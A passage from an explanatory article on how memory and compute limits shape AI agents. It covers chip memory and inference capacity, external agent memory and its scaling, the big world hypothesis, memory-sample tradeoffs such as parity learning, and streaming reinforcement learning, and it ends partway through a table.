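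Chip designers have responded to the shortage by giving each processor more memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more memory. The newer Rubin chip has 288 GB of memory and reads data from it at 22 terabytes per second, according to AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026). The H100 has 80 GB and reads at about 3 terabytes per second.

Better memory also helps explain why the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li, 2026). The index models how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process,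 according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do as much as eight H200s, although it has only about twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Support for lower precision and faster connections between chips help explain the difference. The space the weights take up also matters. If a chip's share of the weights takes 100 GB, an H200 with 141 GB has 41 GB left for conversation caches, while a GB300 with 268 GB has 168 GB, about four times as much.

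The 4.6× figure describes what the hardware could do in theory. In a check with Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, the GB300 reached about half its modelled throughput. If software for older chips comes closer to their potential, actual growth was slower than 4.6×. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity on the index.

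Demand for memory, like demand for compute, can absorb the extra supply. Patel and colleagues argue that developers enlarge their models and contexts to fill whatever memory a new chip provides, and stop using memory-saving techniques until they need them again. This is an observation about the industry rather than a measured law, but it fits the combination of fast growth and rising prices.

### Can cheaper memory take over?

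Cheap storage is too slow for decoding. According to Ma and Patterson, an ordinary flash card holds about 4,000 GB and delivers about 4 GB per second. Reading the 330 GB cache from it would take 82 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds from a B200's own memory. The chip has to read the whole cache again for every token. SemiAnalysis describes how operators move the caches of idle conversations to ordinary memory and solid-state drives, but they have to move each cache back before the model can continue.

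One proposed remedy, high-bandwidth flash, stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM chips. A stack would hold about 512 GB, roughly ten times as much as an HBM stack, and match its read speed. But repeated writing wears flash out, so Ma and Patterson recommend it for frozen weights and reference material that rarely changes. An agent that learned continually would keep rewriting its weights, so it would benefit much less.

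SRAM, the memory built into the processor, is faster but holds much less. The Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, seven times Rubin's speed, but has only 0.5 GB of it. Storing Llama 3 70B at four bits per weight would take 70 such chips, not counting any cache.

### What an agent can use of its own past

The limits described so far concern the model's internal numbers. A million tokens take only about 4 MB as plain text, compared with 330 GB in the cache. An agent that read and wrote ten million tokens a day would produce less than 150 GB of text in ten years. Many developers therefore give their agents an external memory store, a database of notes or past conversations. The agent searches the store and copies the relevant entries into its context, without changing its weights.

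The difficulty is deciding what to write down, finding it later and using it well. Suppose an agent notes a supplier's price in March and a new one in June. Both notes match a question about the price, and the agent may act on the wrong one. If it also stores its own mistaken conclusions, it may later retrieve them as facts. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) cites research in which agents performed worse when their memory grew without restriction, because errors spread through it.

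*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides successful recall into four steps. The store must still contain the information, the agent must find it, the agent must use it, and using it must improve the result. To measure the last step, it compares an agent that has kept its memory with an identical agent whose memory has been erased:

gain at time t = score with memory − score after reset.

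One of its experiments tested Mem0, a popular memory system, with an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The memory store was limited to 8,192 tokens. The agent went through up to 256 training dialogues and answered the same 50 test questions at several points. The results are averages over three random orders of the dialogues.

| Training dialogues | Gain from memory, in percentage points |
|---|---|
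| 64 | +7.10 |
| 128 | −10.43 |
| 256 | −13.93 |

After 128 dialogues, the agent would have done better with no memory. Its store held only 3,858 tokens at the end, so it had not run out of space. Periodically consolidating the notes cut them to about 1,800 tokens, but the agent still finished worse than it would have without memory. These results come from one memory system with one model on one set of questions, so the turning point after 64 dialogues can't be generalized. They do show that experience can make an agent worse even when it has plenty of storage.

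Simpler memory did better in another of the paper's tests, where the agent searched the raw text of past conversations instead of notes that a model had extracted from them. On 100 samples from LongMemEval, a test of recall over long chat histories, accuracy rose from 35% to 44% when the agent could read 2,048 tokens of retrieved text rather than 512. On a second test, LoCoMo, the same increase raised the score by 3.82 points when the store held the full history but by only 0.89 points when it held one eighth, so a larger store helped more when the agent could read more of it.

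### A proposed scaling law for memory

The same paper proposes a scaling law for agents with external memory. It relates the lowest achievable error to four resources: the amount of experience, the size of the store, the amount the agent reads for each question, and the compute it spends on writing and maintaining its notes. If x is the amount of a resource relative to some reference level, then

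error above the minimum ≈ the largest of the four terms a × x^(−α).

The minimum is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. Each resource has its own constants a and α. The largest term dominates, so adding storage reduces the error only while storage is the main shortage. After that, the error stays level until the agent gets more experience, reads more or maintains its notes better.

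The paper derives the exponent for storage in a simple case. Suppose each question requires one fact, and the i-th most popular fact comes up with frequency proportional to i^(−s), where s is greater than 1. An agent that stores the most popular facts will miss a share of questions proportional to (size of store)^(−(s−1)). With s = 1.5, halving the misses takes four times as much storage. With s = 1.2, when rare facts come up more often, it takes 32 times as much.

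The law is still a hypothesis, because its published curves use invented constants and the experiments do not estimate its exponents. It also describes the best possible way of managing a given store, so it cannot predict how a particular system such as Mem0 will behave. The LoCoMo result supports the idea that storage and reading must grow together, but it does not establish the formula.

Extra compute can sometimes make a small memory hold more. GradMem, for example, writes information into a few adjustable vectors by running several learning steps. When it used eight vectors to store 96 pairs of items, correct recall rose from 32.6% with one learning step to 88.4% with five. The task was artificial, and capacity still set a limit, since five steps gave 99.1% recall when there were only 64 pairs to store.

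The memory an agent eventually needs depends on what its experience contains. The paper suggests that the required capacity grows as E^ν, where E is the amount of experience. If the experience consists of unrelated facts, ν is close to 1, so ten times the experience requires about ten times the memory. If common rules connect the facts, ν is lower. At 0.6, for example, ten times the experience requires about four times the memory. An agent that runs out of room may have to relearn what it discarded, as the small electricity forecaster did.

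## Will the world always be too large for the agent?

Better chips and bigger memories let developers build larger agents, but whether those agents still run short of compute and memory also depends on the size of the world they face. In "The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and will remain so no matter how fast hardware improves. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's research programme, already aimed at long-lived agents in a "vastly more complex world".

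The hypothesis is stronger than the obvious point that the world contains more than any agent can store. According to Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed argued in a 2023 talk that the agent cannot represent the best policy for its task even with infinite data. Such an agent is limited by its capacity, so it could not store what further samples would teach it.

Evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to show that good behaviour is too large to store, not just that the world is. For many tasks with a fixed standard of success, good behaviour probably does fit in the agent's memory. The hypothesis is much more convincing for agents that compete with other learners, or that work for years in conditions nobody foresaw.

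### Why better hardware may not close the gap

Javed and Sutton give two reasons why growing compute does not end the problem. One is that better hardware also brings richer sensor data. If a robot's camera is upgraded from one megapixel at 30 pictures a second to eight megapixels at 60, the robot receives 16 times as many pixels per second. Processing them all the same way would use up a sixteenfold improvement in its chip.

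A robot can ignore most of the detail its sensors record. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot whose camera takes larger pictures than the robot can handle, so the designer has them reduced first. Richer sensors make the problem harder only if the extra detail changes what the agent should do, for example by showing a pedestrian in the distance.

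The other reason is that better hardware makes the world more complex, partly because the world contains other agents, which get faster chips too. As noted earlier, the world's installed AI computing power grows about 3.3× a year, while chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. An agent with a fixed budget can therefore improve every year while its share of the world's AI computing power shrinks by a factor of 2.2 a year. This matters a great deal to a trading program, because other programs help set the prices it has to predict, but hardly at all to a robot vacuum cleaner, because distant data centers don't affect the rooms it cleans.

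In their 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed added that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, because they are equally complex. If each system has a trillion bits of memory, storing an exact copy of the other's memory would use all of them, leaving no space for the system's own knowledge or for the program that runs the copy.

The argument rules out exact models, which agents rarely need. A driver has to know whether the car ahead will brake, not everything else the person driving it is thinking. Two copies of one program can even describe each other in a few bits ("the same as me") until their experiences diverge. People also make themselves easier to predict. *models of society are built on models of agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that standardisation makes decisions easier, which is one reason people like a regulated world. But the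 essay also describes markets as systems that keep adapting. A trader who finds a pattern in prices may wipe it out by using it, so traders have to keep relearning how the others behave.

### Tracking and converging

An agent that can't store the best policy has to use an approximation. It can look for the best fixed approximation and stop there, which is called converging, or keep adjusting the approximation to its present surroundings, which is called tracking.

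Suppose an agent walks back and forth between a desert, where the temperature is always 35 degrees, and a mountain, where it is always 5. Each day it predicts the temperature, but it can remember only one number. If it converges on the average, 20, it is wrong by 15 degrees every day. If it tracks the temperature instead, it moves its number halfway toward each day's reading. The table gives the average squared error of both strategies.

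| Days in each place before moving on | Converged agent | Tracking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 400 |
| 5 | 225 | 225 |
| 10 | 225 | 120 |
| 100 | 225 | 12 |

Like Kumar and colleagues' small electricity forecaster, this agent has to keep relearning a world that never changes. Sutton and colleagues analysed tracking in an unchanging task in 2007. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that they found cases where tracking beat an algorithm that converged on the best fixed policy.

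But tracking is better only if the walking agent stays more than five days in each place. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) analyses this kind of tradeoff for simple models trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. It measures a learner's errors during learning rather than how much the learner remembers afterward, and finds that the balance between retaining and adapting depends on a "critical task duration".

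The example also illustrates the main objection to the big world hypothesis. An agent with room for two numbers instead of one can store 35 and 5, check whether it is standing on sand or rock, and never make another error, so it no longer needs to keep learning.

By one definition, a limited agent can converge and still keep updating forever. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) counts the fewest internal states needed to reproduce an agent's behaviour from now on. The agent's behaviour has converged when this number can fall no further. A gambler who will always pull the same lever needs only one state. The tracking agent needs many, but its behaviour also converges because it applies the same halfway rule forever.

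### A world in which capacity always pays

Researchers studying the hypothesis need test problems that an agent cannot outgrow. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for such problems.

They treat an agent's capacity, c, as the amount of information about its past that it can carry from one step to the next. Its error measures how far its predictions fall short of the predictions it could make from its complete history, averaged over an unlimited time. The first requirement is that the error of the best possible agent should fall as

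error ∝ 1 / cᵏ,

where k is a positive constant. With k = 1, ten times the capacity leaves a tenth of the error, and this remains true at every scale.

This formula is a specification for a simulator, not a finding about the real world. Kumar and colleagues took the idea from language models, whose error falls as a power of training compute. They want to avoid a problem with existing benchmarks, in which added capacity soon stops helping. In Permuted MNIST, for example, the agent recognises handwritten digits whose pixels are scrambled in a new way for each task, and a large enough network has little to gain from more capacity. Even an agent with unlimited memory can't predict the next scrambling, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of limited capacity.

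The second requirement is that the best limited agent should never stop taking in new information. Limited capacity alone does not guarantee this. If all parts of the history are equally useful for predicting the future, an agent might as well keep its first thousand observations and ignore the rest. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this case and set it aside as unrealistic, but offer no measurements of how common it is.

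They also show that the error splits into forgetting, which is useful information the agent had and dropped, and implasticity, which is useful information in the latest observation that it failed to take in. Information is useful here if it helps predict the future, so forgetting facts that will never matter again adds nothing to the error. Benchmarks that penalise an agent for every old task it can no longer do therefore don't measure forgetting in this sense.

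Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, solved a problem with very different returns to capacity. A hidden quantity drifts over time, and the agent estimates it from noisy measurements. The agent already knows the laws of the drift and the noise. If it can keep B bits of information about the past, then with a single quantity its limited capacity adds

extra error = λ × 4^(−B),

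where λ is the variance of the best estimate it could make from its whole history. Each extra bit cuts this error to a quarter. The table compares it with an error that falls as 1/capacity, setting both to 100% at one bit.

| Bits retained | One drifting quantity | Error ∝ 1/capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 10% |

The drifting quantity never stops changing, so the agent must keep updating its estimate forever, but it does practically as well with ten bits of memory as with unlimited memory. A task that requires endless updating therefore doesn't always require a large agent.

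The same theory shows how a 1/capacity law could arise. Suppose there are infinitely many independent quantities, and the variance of the i-th largest is proportional to 1/i². The best agent uses its bits on the first n quantities and ignores the rest. Here n grows in proportion to capacity, and the ignored variances add up to about 1/n, so the error falls as 1/capacity. The law for external memory described earlier has the same form, with rare facts in place of small quantities. Whether a real task is "big" therefore depends on how quickly the importance of its details declines, which researchers would have to measure for each task.

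Kumar and colleagues demonstrate their requirements with Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. With an unlimited row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The experiment used a ring of 32 cells, and the agent saw 16 of them. Each run lasted 100 steps and started from a whole number written in binary, which increased by one for the next run. Neural networks had to predict the visible cells up to 16 steps ahead. For predictions further ahead, doubling the size of the network roughly halved its error.

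That matches the 1/capacity requirement, but this world is tiny. Three neighbouring cells can have only eight patterns, so the complete law fits in eight bits. An agent that knew the law and kept track of all 32 cells could predict 16 steps ahead with about 500 table lookups. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited capacity could work out the full state from its history. The networks gained from extra size because they had to approximate the law from half the cells, and a better-designed agent might have gained nothing from being larger. Only the unlimited version of this world keeps exposing the agent to new influences from cells it has never seen.

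### An agent inside the Game of Life

A designer can always raise a limit set by hand, so Lewandowski and colleagues look for a setting in which the limit comes from the agent's place in the world. Their agent is embedded, meaning it is built from the same material as its environment and follows the same laws.

Lewandowski and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. The same rule sets every cell's next colour, based on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite this simple rule, Life can simulate a general-purpose computer, and so in principle any learning program. A finite patch of the grid would hold the agent's internal state, and nearby cells would carry its observations and actions. The researchers use Life only to show that such environments exist, and do not propose building an agent in it.

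They prove that an agent of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that sees only part of its environment. The agent also has limits that no upgrade removes. A patch of ten cells has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Without outside input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. A larger patch can take longer to repeat, but it is still finite, while the grid around it is infinite.

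This guarantees that the world is larger than the agent, which nobody disputed. To show that the agent should keep learning, Lewandowski and colleagues give it a particular goal, which they call interactivity. The definition uses algorithmic complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

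An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a very short program describes its future. An agent that chooses its actions by coin flip also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires a future that is complicated on its own but simple to derive from the past.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises roughly in proportion to its capacity. More capacity always helps, as the big world hypothesis requires. They also prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. Nobody can compute K in general, so this second proof uses a practical substitute. It takes the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor and subtracts those of a copy that continues to learn:

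interactivity ≈ sum of (frozen copy's error² − learning copy's error²).

When learning stops, the copies are identical and the score is zero. The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows from the choice of goal. An agent in the same infinite grid that only had to keep one cell black might learn how to do it and then have nothing left to learn. Interactivity may also be a poor measure of adaptation. A device that records a long random signal and later plays it back would score highly, because its future behavior is complicated but copied from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures adaptability, but they call this a thesis to reflect its "speculative and philosophical nature".

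Their experiment has no outside environment at all. The agent's action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and its only observation is its own previous action. At each step, the following happens:

1. The policy network plans ten actions ahead.
2. A frozen predictor and a learning predictor both try to forecast them.
3. The training program adjusts the policy to widen the gap between their errors.
4. The agent takes one action, and the real predictor learns from it.

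The policy has to produce behaviour that is always both new to its predictor and learnable. Deep linear networks managed this, producing slowly changing waves and sustaining their interactivity. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are common in modern AI, collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. The linear networks did slightly better when made wider and much better when made deeper.

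More capacity seems to help here, but only in an unusual sense of "capacity". A stack of linear layers computes a linear function however deep it is, so extra layers don't let it represent anything more complicated. They change how quickly it can move from one linear function to another. The ReLU networks may also have failed partly because of the training method. They had at most four layers, but planning ten actions ahead made them behave like forty-layer networks in training, which can be unstable. The experiment tests whether a network can keep changing, so it can't show how large the real world is compared with an agent.

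### The case for compact solutions

Many problems are far larger than their solutions. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers to add, but a child can learn one procedure that adds them all. Go has more legal positions than the observable universe has atoms, but AlphaZero did not need to store them, because a trained network and some search were enough to beat the strongest earlier programs. If problems like these are typical, the best plan is to build an over-parameterised agent, train it until it finds the solution, and then stop training.

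Language models are the best evidence for this view. They are trained on far more text than they can memorise, yet with their weights frozen they handle sentences that nobody has written before. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls their fluency an amazing scientific breakthrough that nobody anticipated. Fluent language once looked like a skill that might have no compact solution.

Stopping learning has practical advantages too. Sutton says developers make sure that a language model's knowledge is correct and then freeze it. An agent that keeps changing needs some other way to stay correct, and he says Oak Lab's biggest ambition is to build a mind that can do this. Developers can also test a frozen agent once and copy it a million times, but they will have to check every agent separately if each one learns on its own.

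An agent with fixed weights can track a changing world without retraining if those weights contain a good enough method for using new information. The walking agent's halfway rule never changes, but the one number it remembers does. Similarly, a language model's weights stay fixed while its context changes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that developers now also update agents through external memory and stored skills.

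An agent can also use its environment as memory, even when the environment is too large for it to remember in full. Martin and colleagues study what they call artifacts, observations that reliably reveal something about the past, such as a folded page that shows where a reader stopped. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation the agent can drop without losing information about what comes next. They then trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Agents with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path collected more reward than agents with 64 weights and no visible path. The experimenters drew that path, which gives directions as well as memory, so this result probably overstates the effect. But the effect also appeared when agents left paths of their own.

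### When does the remainder matter?

Javed argues in the interview that there are infinitely many things to learn, so no single system can learn them all. That is true, but what remains unlearned may not matter for a given task. If an agent's error falls as 1/capacity, the slowest decline discussed here, then cutting its error at sorting parcels from 1% to the 0.1% its owner would accept takes ten times the capacity. At the current rate of chip improvement, a fixed budget will buy that much capacity in about six years. The agent will then be accurate enough for its owner, even though the world still contains endless detail it doesn't know.

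Contests are different because they have no fixed standard. A trading program with a 0.1% error still loses to one with 0.05%, and both must keep improving as their rivals do. Better hardware improves the rivals as well as the agent, so the standard rises too. Javed and Sutton's point about other agents is strongest here.

Compact solutions also fail when conditions change in ways the training data did not cover. Sutton mentions the friction and wear in a robot's motors, which no simulation captures exactly. Javed describes people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some relearn how by watching their feet. An engineer could have prepared a frozen controller for that injury only by anticipating it. Learning is most valuable when each possible change is rare but there are so many that an unexpected one is almost certain to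 happen eventually.

Adaptation through context covers only some of these cases. It works when the frozen weights already contain a suitable method, as when a model needs only a new price or a user's address. Javed accepts that context changes a model's state but argues that an agent must also be able to change its weights, because people form new concepts as well as collect new facts. Athletes, for example, invent names for very particular movements. *Continual Learning in Transition* likewise discusses structural ceilings on how much ability developers can add through longer contexts. How far a frozen model can adapt through context is an empirical question, and the answer has changed quickly as models have improved.

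A direct test would compare frozen and learning agents at several sizes, with equal total budgets. If the frozen agent's disadvantage shrinks toward zero as both get larger, the task has a compact solution; if it persists, the task is still too large for the agent. Neither formal paper includes this comparison on a practical task. Tests on Rule 110 and on a network that predicts its own actions can show that a learning algorithm copes with a big world, but not how many real jobs take place in one.

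### Designing and testing agents for a big world

If a task turns out to be big, its designer should build an agent that approximates the solution well for its current situation and revises that approximation as it moves on, rather than wait for an agent that can hold the whole solution. The designer also has to decide what to leave out. In the drifting-quantities problem, the best agent gives the most bits to the quantities that vary most and none to those that vary less than a cutoff amount.

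Learning algorithms that need little compute also become more attractive, because compute used on an elaborate update cannot go towards a larger network or more frequent updates. According to the Amii summary, Javed concluded that algorithms that learn continually with little compute are promising for big worlds, and showed that some methods that work well in over-parameterised agents fail in such worlds. Orenstein and colleagues add that a long-lived agent should be able to change how much it computes. Its surroundings will change, and compute may get cheaper during its lifetime, so a fixed routine will eventually waste resources or leave them unused.

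Benchmarks have to change too, because researchers can beat many existing ones by using more resources. On common tests of continual learning, methods that need too many resources for most practical uses have already overcome forgetting. In the call for a workshop on RL in big worlds, Vincent (2026) suggests making the environment use more resources than the agent and letting the agent observe only a small part of the environment. A researcher can do this on an ordinary computer by shrinking the agent, without simulating anything as complex as a city.

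The choice of limit affects which agent does better. By the figures given earlier, fetching a 16-bit weight from ordinary memory takes about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, over a hundred times the energy of one 16-bit operation on an H100. Two agents that perform the same number of operations can therefore use very different amounts of energy, depending on how often they reuse each weight they fetch. A limit on energy use, such as the 20 watts that Sutton and Javed are aiming for, would favour the agent that fetches less, whereas a limit on operations would not distinguish between them.

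It is also easy to set a memory limit that leaves out part of an agent's memory. Martin and colleagues measure an agent's capacity by its adjustable weights and don't count the replay buffer. The smallest neural network in their study has about 2,300 weights, while a thousand stored observations of 24 × 24 pixels contain 576,000 values. Leaving out the buffer is reasonable in their study because all the agents they compare have the same one. In a comparison of different designs, an agent could keep most of its memory in the buffer, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

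Lewandowski and colleagues object that all such limits are somewhat arbitrary, and that keeping agents small rules out the scaling that has driven much of AI's progress. Researchers can address part of this objection by testing each method at several budgets instead of one. A method that performs best at every budget is likely to stay useful as hardware improves. If it performs best only at the smallest budget, it may just be a good way to save memory until hardware gets cheaper.

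## Do tighter limits on memory and compute force an agent to use more samples?

Tighter limits on memory and compute can force an agent to use more samples, sometimes vastly more. An agent may have enough memory to store an answer but not enough to store the evidence it needs to find that answer. In one mathematical problem, a learner with enough memory can work out a secret string of bits from about as many samples as the string has bits, but a learner with too little memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the string's length. Practical agents rarely face such a large increase. In recent experiments, agents that stored no past experience did at least as well on Atari games as a standard agent that stored a million steps, though they did worse at controlling simulated robots.

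### A learner without limits

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner with unlimited compute and memory. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It weights a program L bits long by 2^(−L), so shorter programs count more. It then predicts by weighted vote, and programs that predict badly lose influence as data arrive.

Solomonoff later proved that this learner makes only a limited amount of error, however long it goes on. If the data are a sequence of bits from a process that some program can describe, then

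expected sum of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. The factor in front is about 0.35. If K is 1,000, the total is at most 347, so the learner can expect fewer than 1,400 predictions that miss the true probability by 0.5 or more. (K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount.)

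No computer can run this learner, because it would have to compute what every program eventually prints, and no general method can determine which programs run forever. Limiting programs to 100 bits and a fixed running time would make the calculation possible in principle, but would still leave about 10³⁰ programs to check. Practical learners examine far fewer possibilities, so they may need more samples.

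### Learning a 100-bit secret

Parity learning shows how many more samples a learner can need when it is short of memory. The learner must find a secret string of n bits. Each sample gives a random set of positions and whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If the secret is 1011 and the sample gives the first two positions, the answer is "odd". Each sample is an equation, and the learner can combine equations to work out individual bits. For example, if one sample shows that the first two bits contain an odd number of ones and another shows that the second bit is 0, the first bit must be 1.

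With a 100-bit secret, a learner that stores its equations needs about 102 samples on average, and 110 are enough 99.9% of the time. Each equation takes 101 bits, one for each position and one for the answer, so 100 equations take about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) puts the requirement for an n-bit secret at (n + 1)² bits. The learner then solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

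A learner with little more than 100 bits of memory can hold one candidate secret, test it on new samples and move to the next candidate when it fails. Ruling out a wrong candidate takes two samples on average. The learner has to go through about half of the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, which takes roughly 10³⁰ samples, or 40 trillion years at a billion samples a second.

Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n to learn an n-bit secret. For n = 100, the threshold is 400 bits, four times the length of the secret. Raz also sketches methods between the two extremes. The table applies them to the 100-bit secret.

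| Method | Memory, in bits | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Store all the equations | 10,000 | 102 |
| Simplify the equations after each sample | 2,500 | 200 |
| Use only samples that leave out the last 25 positions | 1,400 | 5 billion |
| Test one candidate at a time | just over 100 | 10³⁰ |

The second method saves memory because the learner doesn't have to store the predictable pattern in the first columns of the simplified equations. The third reduces the problem to 75 unknowns by using only samples that leave out all of the last 25 positions, but only one sample in 34 million does. Saving 1,100 bits therefore requires 25 million times as many samples.

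The proof relies on the fact that a memory of B bits has only 2^B possible states. Raz first considers a learner whose every state stands for a set of equations known to be true. To reach a particular well-informed state, the learner has to receive many samples that happen to fit that state's equations. The chance of this is about 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. If B is well below cn², there are so few states that the total chance of reaching any well-informed one is still tiny. The harder half of the proof shows that a learner of this kind can imitate any other.

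The theorem leaves the exponential growth rate unspecified, so it doesn't give a minimum number of samples for n = 100. It also doesn't settle what is possible with between 400 and 2,500 bits of memory. It assumes that the learner can revisit a sample only if it has stored it, so a dataset on disk counts as memory. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), Garg, Raz and Tal showed that a learner that reads the same samples twice still needs a very large number of them if its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5.

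Better hardware can eliminate this kind of shortage. Even for a million-bit secret, the second method in the table needs only about 31 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one H100. Below the threshold, making up for the shortage with more samples soon becomes infeasible.

### When compute is the shortage

Suppose one parity answer in ten is wrong. About 200 samples still contain enough information to identify a 100-bit secret, since each carries roughly half a bit. But elimination fails, because combining equations also combines their errors. A learner could check all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates against the 200 samples, which would take far too much computation. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method, but it uses vastly more samples. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) extends the memory results to unreliable answers like these.

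Neural networks face a similar tradeoff in sparse parity, where only a few positions affect the answer. If three positions out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a program that checked them all would almost always find the right one from 20 samples. A network that learns by gradual adjustment finds the right set less easily, because no position helps predict the answer on its own.

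Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that such a network needs a large size, a large dataset, many training steps or many lucky guesses, and that more of one can make up for less of another. In their theory and experiments, wider networks learned from fewer samples, as did networks whose neurons started with only a few connections. They compare width to a parallel search, because a network with more neurons is more likely to have one that starts out well placed to find the pattern.

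A simplified example shows why. Suppose each neuron starts connected to 10 of the 50 positions, chosen at random. About one neuron in 163 will be connected to all three relevant positions. A network of 100 neurons has a 46% chance of containing at least one such neuron, and a network of 1,000 has a 99.8% chance. The wider network takes ten times the memory and compute per sample. Scaling laws for language models show a related pattern, in which larger models reach a given error with fewer tokens.

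### Agents that discard their experience

In reinforcement learning, the designer can often choose how much experience an agent keeps. DQN, a standard Atari-playing agent, stores up to a million steps in a replay buffer. At 84 × 84 pixels, a million frames take about 7 gigabytes. In streaming reinforcement learning, the agent updates its network once from each new step and then discards that step.

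Until recently, deep networks hardly learned without stored past experience. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) cut the buffers of standard agents to a single step and tried 30 settings for each task, but the results were still close to random play. Agents with small buffers also did poorly, and performance recovered only with large ones. This looked like a tradeoff between memory and samples.

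Much of the trouble turned out to come from unstable updates. An agent with a buffer averages over a batch of old steps, so one unusual step has little effect. A streaming agent lacks this protection. The remedy, a set of techniques called Stream-X, keeps observations, rewards and the network's internal signals on a steady scale, and starts with most connections at zero. It also limits every update. If u is the change that the latest step suggests for a weight w, the revised version of the method computes

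v ← max(βv, |u|), then w ← w + α × u / v,

where α is the step size and β is just below 1. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than α at once.

The agent also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading sum of its recent gradients (how each weight affects its predictions). When a reward arrives, the trace lets the agent give some credit to earlier actions. With the settings used, a step ten moves back counts about a tenth as much as the latest one. The trace stays the same size however much experience the agent gathers.

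A 2026 revision of the work compares streaming and standard agents trained on the same number of samples, with 200 million frames (about 39 days of play) for each Atari game and 5 million steps for each control task. The table gives median scores, where 0 is random play or worse and 1 is the best average result any agent in the comparison achieved on that task.

| Agents | 58 Atari games | 50 control tasks |
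|---|---|---|
| Standard, one stored step | below 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Stream-X, no stored steps | 0.975 | 0.519 |
| Standard, full buffer | 0.662 | 1.0 |

The last figure for control is based on the better of two standard agents on each task, which favours the standard agents. These were SAC, which stored a million steps, and PPO, which collects 2,048 steps, learns from them and discards them. The Atari result doesn't prove that stored experience is useless, since DQN is an old design and lacks some of the stabilising techniques in Stream-X.

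This also explains a disagreement about sample efficiency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* presents the original Stream-X agents as equal to batch methods, while other researchers call streaming agents severely sample-inefficient. Matching DQN is a much easier standard than matching agents that reuse stored experience many times, because DQN makes fewer than one update per new step.

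However, streaming saves a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues trained a streaming agent to play a simple version of Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. The network, its trace and its running statistics took about 70 kilobytes, whereas storing a million of the game's small frames would take about a gigabyte. The agent's win rate rose from 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps.

### Getting more out of each step

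Better update rules have since narrowed the gap on control tasks. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, choose the size of each update by its effect on the agent's prediction rather than on its weights. If the agent predicts a total reward of 10 and the latest step suggests 14, for example, the update might aim to correct a tenth of the error and move the prediction to 10.4. In the simplest case the step size is

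α = η / ‖g‖²,

where η is the fraction to correct and g is the gradient of the prediction. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights has a large effect, so the step gets smaller.

On several simulated robots, this closed most of the gap with agents that use replay. One SAC update took more than 100 times as many FLOP as one of these streaming updates. On those tasks, the extra memory and compute therefore improved sample efficiency only a little.

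Extra compute can help when the agent uses it to learn more from each step. In *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026), streaming agents also learned to predict their own internal representations of the next five observations. The table shows average scores across 26 Atari games, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score.

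| Streaming agent | 40 million frames | 100 million frames |
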